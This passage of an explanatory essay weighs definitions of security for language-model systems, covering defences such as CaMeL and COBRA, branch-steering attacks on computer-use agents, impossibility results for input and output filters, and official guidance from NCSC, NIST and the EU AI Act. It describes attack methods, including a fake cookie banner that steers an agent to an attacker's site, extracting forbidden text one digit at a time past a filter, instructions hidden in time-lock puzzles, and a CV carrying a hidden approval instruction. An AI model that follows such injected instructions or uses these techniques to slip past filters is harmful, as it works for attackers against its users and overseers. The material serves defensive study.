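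In the paper's headline result, protected agents retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts worked. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent could do, the protected version solved 62 in five attempts but only 31 in one. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while a version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it called the planner again at every step with the full history.

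An attacker can target any of those branches. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie banners, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. They call this branch steering. The attacker makes the agent take a path that the planner had already approved, without adding any instructions. Neither checking the screen against the page's code nor asking a second model reliably stopped it.

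Several of the same researchers then tested the problem on 101 tasks in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026). They report that branch steering succeeded 94.4% of the time against standard agents and 89.5% against agents that only separated the two models. Their remedy, COBRA, restores the kind of restriction that CaMeL's rules provide by limiting in advance which destinations and values each branch may use. It cut the success rate to zero while retaining 97% utility on tasks without an attack. However, the team wrote both the test and the defence, and the defence depends on how well the planner can guess, before the agent has seen a page, where each branch might legitimately lead.

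## Which definition of a secure language system holds up

COBRA's developers reported that no branch-steering attack succeeded against it. Most developers of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues retested had also reported success rates close to zero, and those defences failed. The value of such a figure depends on what people mean by "secure", and the cases so far contain five meanings:

1. The system passes a fixed list of attacks. Every attack on the list has a success rate below a stated limit.
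2. It withstands adaptive attackers within a stated budget. No attacker with a given level of access, number of queries and amount of computing can break a stated goal with more than a stated probability, even knowing how the defence works.
3. It is certified within a set of changes. For a particular input, a proof shows that no change in the set alters the model's answer.
4. Its design enforces a property. Ordinary software keeps every action within a stated rule, whatever the model outputs.
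5. It is costly to break and its developer repairs it quickly. An attacker spends more on finding an exploit than the exploit yields before the repair.

The definition that holds up best is a property enforced by the system's design, because it doesn't depend on predicting what attackers will write. But this definition works only for goals that someone can state as a rule. For other goals, the right standard is resistance to attackers who adapt to the defenses, although no test can prove that a system meets it.

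### What failed attacks prove

A fixed list of attacks is a good way to check that an update has not reopened an old weakness. But it is flawed as a definition of security because the defender picks the attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper on image classifiers, concluded that a defence must also stop attacks that nobody has developed yet.

A tester might respond by trying many more attacks. Suppose that $n$ independent attempts all fail. If each had a probability $p$ of success, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^n$. The highest $p$ that keeps this chance at 5% or more is

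$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 attempts, this gives 0.99%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%, since a higher rate would produce 300 straight failures less than 5% of the time.

A rate of 1% is still high for a system that strangers can attack repeatedly. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the tester would need about three million failed attacks in a row.

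Even these figures hold only if the attacker's attempts resemble the tester's and no attempt depends on the one before. An adaptive attacker violates both conditions. Suppose writing an attack involves ten yes-or-no choices, such as whether to sound formal and whether to mention a deadline, and only one of the 1,024 combinations works. A tester who picks combinations at random has a 75% chance of failing 300 times in a row, and after those failures would correctly conclude that random messages succeed less than 1% of the time.

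An attacker who can see a score that rises with every correct choice is certain to succeed within 11 attempts by changing one choice at a time and keeping the changes that raise the score. Without the score, the attacker would do hardly better than the tester.

In general, let $p_i$ be the chance that attempt $i$ works after all the earlier ones have failed. The chance of success within $k$ attempts is

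$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k} (1 - p_i).$$

Every $p_i$ is the same when attempts are independent, but $p_i$ rises if the attacker learns, and random testing doesn't show how fast. The formula for independent attempts can also overstate the danger, as it would have for NIST's 25 repeated tries.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that an experiment can prove a defence broken but cannot prove it robust. If testers fail to break a defence, the harder they tried, the stronger the evidence that it is robust.

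### The worst case over a class of attackers

The adaptive definition takes the maximum over attackers, not over texts. Let $\mathcal{A}_B$ be the set of all attack procedures that a budget $B$ allows, where a procedure is any way of choosing the next input from the replies so far. A system $f$ is secure for a goal $G$ if

$$\max_{A \in \mathcal{A}_B} \Pr[A \text{ makes } f \text{ violate } G] \le \varepsilon.$$

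A developer might set $G$ as "no file leaves the company", $B$ as 800 queries with no access to scores, and $\varepsilon$ as 0.1%. A claim that omits any of the three is too vague to test.

Cryptographers define security the same way. Nasr and colleagues note that cryptographic definitions cover every possible attacker within some limit on computing power, including attackers whose methods nobody has invented yet.

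The security claim is false if any procedure in $\mathcal{A}_B$ succeeds more often than $\varepsilon$ allows. But a tester can run only a few of these procedures, and the claim is still unproven if all the ones tested fail.

Cryptographers face the same problem and partly get around it by proving that anyone who could break a particular scheme could also solve a mathematical problem, such as factoring very large numbers, that experts have failed to solve quickly for decades. A defence that relies on a language model recognising an attack has no such proof. Its developer has only the record of failed attempts to break it, which usually covers a few months.

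### Proofs and enforced rules

Certification avoids this difficulty because it makes no assumption about the attacker's computing power. But it covers only a specified set of changes to the input, and an attacker can make others. For images, one reasonable set allows each pixel to change by at most 8/255 of its range. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that chatbots have no similar set. Someone who wants a classifier to mistake a cat for a dog has to leave a recognisable cat in the picture, because if the picture showed a dog, the classifier would be right. Instructions for making a bomb are harmful whatever the prompt was, so someone attacking a chatbot can write any prompt.

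A design guarantee does not need a set of permitted inputs. If $m$ is any behaviour of the model, $u$ any untrusted content and $\Pi$ the set of permitted actions, the guarantee is that

$$\text{actions}(m, u) \subseteq \Pi \quad \text{for every } m \text{ and every } u.$$

This definition covers every $m$, so it still holds if the attacker controls the model completely. The difficult parts are writing a $\Pi$ that excludes everything the organisation wants to prevent and building software that enforces it correctly. CaMeL's leaks through skipped assignments were faults in the software. The halved figures in Måløy's Word attack would be a gap in $\Pi$, because no simple rule can tell a false sales figure from a true one.

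The same product can therefore be secure in one respect and not in another. Suppose an assistant summarises invoices and prepares payments, and a separate program refuses any payment to an account missing from an approved list. No wording on an invoice can get round that check. But the model still writes the summary, and an attacker may be able to make it misstate the amount owed. The developer could guarantee that only approved accounts get paid, but could offer only test results on whether the amounts are correct.

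### Costs and repairs

Where neither a proof nor a rule is possible, the developer can try to make attacks unprofitable. Let $C$ be the cost of finding a working exploit, $g$ what it earns per day and $d$ the number of days until the repair. An attacker who wants money has no reason to start if

$$C > g\,d.$$

An exploit that costs $20,000 to find and earns $1,000 a day loses money if the flaw is fixed within 14 days, but makes a profit if the fix takes 30. OpenAI aimed for roughly this kind of security with Atlas, fixing flaws quickly enough that attacks lose money.

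The calculation must also include the cost of the next exploit. If the repair blocks only one wording and a new wording costs $500, the attacker is back in profit after half a day. Måløy got past both of Microsoft's repairs within days, so fast repairs alone would not have made his attack unprofitable. They also do little against an attacker who needs to succeed only once, because stealing files may take only minutes.

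Spam filtering shows that this modest kind of security can be worth having. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) praises earlier work on a filter built to withstand a trick spammers used, deliberately misspelling suspicious words. The filter would still have failed in the worst case, and nobody has built a perfect one since, but it dealt with an attack that real email systems faced.

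### Arguments that filters cannot stop everything

Many developers filter a model's inputs, its outputs, or both. Two theoretical papers argue that such filters can never be complete. Both papers are mainly about preventing harmful answers, so they apply more directly to jailbreaks than to prompt injection.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, begin with filters that judge computer programs:

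1. Language models can read and write programs.
2. Whether a program is acceptable depends on what it does, not on how its code looks.
3. Some behaviours are acceptable and others are not.
4. By Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, no algorithm can correctly sort every possible program by a property of this kind.

No filter can therefore judge every program correctly. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues concede that it does not strictly cover real computers, but they point to virus detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice. The theorem also allows for a filter that blocks every program it cannot verify as harmless, which would let nothing harmful through but would also block many harmless programs.

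Their next argument applies to answers of limited length, and so to real systems:

1. The model can disguise its answer with any reversible transformation that the user describes, such as a cipher.
2. If a text is forbidden, the disguised version is forbidden too for a user who can reverse the disguise.
3. The filter sees only the answer and does not know which disguises the user can reverse.

Any innocent answer might then be a forbidden one in disguise, so the filter has to block everything or nothing. The reasoning is valid, but it relies on a rule that forbids a text if it could possibly hide something forbidden. A cake recipe could stand for bomb instructions only under a code that turns one into the other, and a user who doesn't have the instructions cannot work out such a code. A user can set up an ordinary cipher without having the instructions, but its output usually looks like gibberish,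 which a filter could refuse. Glukhov and colleagues also accept that models make mistakes with complicated transformations unless they can run code, and that the strict result does not cover a filter that reads the user's request along with the answer.

A user can also split a forbidden request into harmless parts, ask for each in a separate session and combine the answers. Glukhov and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the filter allows only two answers, such as "yes" and "no". The user has the model encode the forbidden text as ones and zeros and asks for one digit at a time. A text of 1,000 characters, at eight digits each, would take 8,000 questions. Nothing forbidden would ever reach the filter, but a provider that counted requests would almost certainly notice.

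Glukhov and colleagues recommend something close to this. They want developers to treat the problem as one of computer security, by controlling access and monitoring users, and to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones when a model has tools. A provider could also approve every permitted input and output in advance, which would turn the model into a very large lookup table. Ilia Shumailov, who co-wrote the paper, later helped design CaMeL, which applies the same security approach to agents.

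#### Instructions hidden in a puzzle

An encrypted message that looks like ordinary prose would avoid the problem of gibberish. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show how to construct one in a prompt, given four premises:

1. The filter has much less computing time than the model. If it had as much, the developer could use the filter in place of the model, and would then have to ask what keeps the filter safe.
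2. The filter has to accept ordinary prompts, and these vary a great deal.
3. Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to set but slow to solve, even with many computers working at once.
4. The model solves any such puzzle in its prompt and obeys the instruction inside.

The best-known puzzle asks for the value of

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

which is the remainder after dividing $r^{2^t}$ by $n$. Here $n$ is the product of two secret primes, $p$ and $q$. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to square $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times in sequence. The setter can first reduce the exponent $2^t$ to its remainder on division by $(p-1)(q-1)$, which takes very little work.

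With $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, the solver starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping the remainder on division by 77 each time, and gets 16. The setter divides $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates $2^4 = 16$. With a large enough $t$ and primes too big to guess, the solver could need days to calculate what the setter can calculate in a moment.

The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction so that the puzzle's solution is the key. A program that generates text chooses at random between possible next words, and the attacker uses the puzzle and the encrypted message to make those choices instead. The resulting prompt reads like any other. A filter could tell it from a harmless one only by solving the puzzle, which it doesn't have time to do, but the model recovers the message and follows it.

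The argument depends most on its fourth premise. Ball and colleagues prove that a model with this behaviour can exist. They accept that it is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones, and cite a 2016 attack that took over $60 million from Ethereum contracts through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. Their theorem rules out a filter that protects every possible model, but it does not show that any particular product lacks an adequate one. The theorem is probably most relevant to a company that puts a filter around a model it did not train and has no other reason to trust.

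A similar result holds for filters on the model's output. Ball and colleagues show that even a filter with more computing power than the model can fail, but only where harm is difficult to recognise. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. One of their examples of hidden harm is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. A program would struggle to detect that, but it can easily check whether an email is going to an unapproved address. Design guarantees work because they restrict actions that software can recognise.

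The paper extends its argument to filters that rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it. This result assumes that a watermark hidden in text can survive the rewriting, because an attacker could then hide an instruction in the same way. The plain-language step that Bethany and colleagues tested on fact-checkers is a filter of this type, although their attacker used no hidden message.

Training has a theoretical limit too. Glukhov and colleagues cite earlier work showing that if a trained model has any chance of misbehaving, some prompt makes it misbehave to an arbitrary degree. This doesn't show that anyone can find the prompt, so a developer can still hope to meet the adaptive definition, which requires only that attackers fail within their budget.

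### Whether real attackers are that capable

Giving the attacker hundreds of queries and full knowledge of the defence may seem too generous. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that people who attack machine learning in practice use simple tactics, which is why companies have not prioritised defences against sophisticated attacks. The phishing study with cropped and blurred images that NIST describes is theirs. They also searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples.

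Their description of Facebook's spam detector shows why sophisticated attacks may not be worthwhile. The detector has four layers, and the first ones block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The verdict is delayed and combines several layers, so a spammer may not learn which part of a message led to the verdict, or even that a model was involved. An attacker in that position lacks the feedback that made the ten-choice example so easy.

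Apruzzese and colleagues also question how researchers measure the resources an attack requires. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-place team needed 608, but the third-place team submitted first and the winners last. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. Counting queries leaves out the time people spend thinking. Of 88 papers on attacking machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars.

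They conclude from this that defences against attackers with limited knowledge have value, because such attackers are more common. But they qualify the claim in their title, writing on their poster that real attackers may compute gradients after all, "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

Part of the objection no longer applies to language models, because most of the attacks that broke the twelve defences used no gradients. The human contestants, who beat every challenge set for them, wrote messages and watched what the agent did. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses a gradient attack, but notes that an attacker could follow the same procedure without gradients by choosing changes at random and keeping the best.

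A cipher may stay in use for decades, and its designers cannot know who will attack it or with what tools, so they define the attacker by resources rather than by usual methods and leave a wide safety margin. Language systems have a similar need because one person can work out an attack that thousands can copy, and agents that write attack programs are making new attacks easier to work out.

The comparison is limited, though, because extra protection for an agent often means fewer completed tasks, as happened with PIGuard and CaMeL. A longer cipher key makes an attack enormously harder while adding almost no work for the user, but an agent's developer cannot simply add a wide safety margin. It makes sense to test security claims against strong attackers, and to use evidence about real attackers to decide which weaknesses to repair first. A company that assumes a weak attacker should state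 a small $B$ in its claim.

### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

All five definitions require a way to tell whether the system has failed. For a classifier, this means counting wrong labels. Rando and colleagues argue that language models have made security harder to define, achieve and evaluate, and warn that another decade of research may bring no meaningful progress.

"Harmful" has no formal definition, and a harmful output does not always reveal a new weakness. For example, the model may only be repeating a harmful text that the user supplied. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether outputs are harmful, and Rando and colleagues describe several ways this can go wrong. Some judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. An attack on the target model can also work on the judge. And if a defence uses the same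 judge to screen its own answers, it is guaranteed a perfect score.

Companies also change their models without announcing it, and often add protection against newly reported attacks. This benefits users, but when an attack stops working, outside researchers cannot tell whether the company fixed the weakness or only blocked the published example.

A successful prompt injection is easier to define, because a program can check whether, for example, an agent sent an email to a stranger. Rando and colleagues agree that the attacker's goal is usually clear here, and say the difficulty comes from the unlimited range of possible texts and the resources needed to build realistic tests. The clearer definition helps explain why design guarantees have advanced further for agents than for chatbots, since a developer can write a rule about who receives a file but not one that covers every answer that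 might help a criminal.

Some researchers are more optimistic and point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but as of 2025 they saw little improvement in the worst case. The low rates OpenAI has since published for GPT-5.6 do not settle the disagreement, because they are also averages.

Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers state whether they aim to expose a danger in a real product or to advance the science. A paper with the first aim can be valuable even if "harm" stays vague, but one with the second should choose a small, precisely defined problem, as image researchers did when they limited changes to pixels. That problem is still largely unsolved after ten years, which is a reason to doubt that harder ones will be solved quickly.

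### What official texts ask for

The NIST report AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), provides common terms for attacks, classifies them, and discusses defences and their limitations. It is guidance and sets no threshold for calling a system secure. Slides from a NIST presentation by Apostol Vassilev state that AI algorithms have no "information-theoretic security guarantees", meaning guarantees that hold against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Most everyday encryption also lacks these guarantees, so their absence alone does not make a system unsafe. It is more serious that AI algorithms lack any guarantee against attackers with realistic computing power.

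The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives more direct advice in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C. The post compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a well-known flaw in websites. In SQL injection, a visitor types part of a database command into a form, and the website passes it to the database, which runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never treats the text as a command.

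A language model does not separate instructions from data, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C thinks that prompt injection may therefore never be fully fixed. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the "confused deputy" flaw, in which an outsider tricks a privileged program into misusing its powers for them. CaMeL restores the separation for commands but not for the data they use.

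His practical advice combines enforced design with higher costs for the attacker:

- Developers should limit what the system can do with ordinary software. One simple rule is that a model reading a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger.
- They can mark untrusted text or train the model to resist instructions in it, as long as they regard this as reducing the risk. Lists of forbidden phrases are a poor method because an attacker can always reword, and buyers should distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.
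- They should record the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually need several tries, so failed calls can give early warning.
- If the organisation cannot accept the risk that remains, it may have chosen a bad use for a language model.

David C fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into much of the web without protecting them. SQL injection attacks became rare only after a decade of breaches.

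He links his advice to TS 104 223, a specification of baseline security requirements for AI systems from the European standards body ETSI. ETSI has also issued a full European standard on the same subject, EN 304 223. Its requirements cover a system from design and testing through maintenance and retirement, so meeting them is continuing work rather than a test that a product passes once.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act goes further because it is legally binding. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Developers must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples. These measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, but the article specifies no test, attacker or success rate, so a developer could try to meet it under any of the five definitions.

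Developers also have more time to comply, because an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Software that screens job applications generally counts as high-risk. That would cover an example in David C's post, in which a candidate hides an instruction in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. An assistant that drafts ordinary business reports generally does not count as high-risk, so Article 15 would probably not apply to the attack on Copilot for Word.
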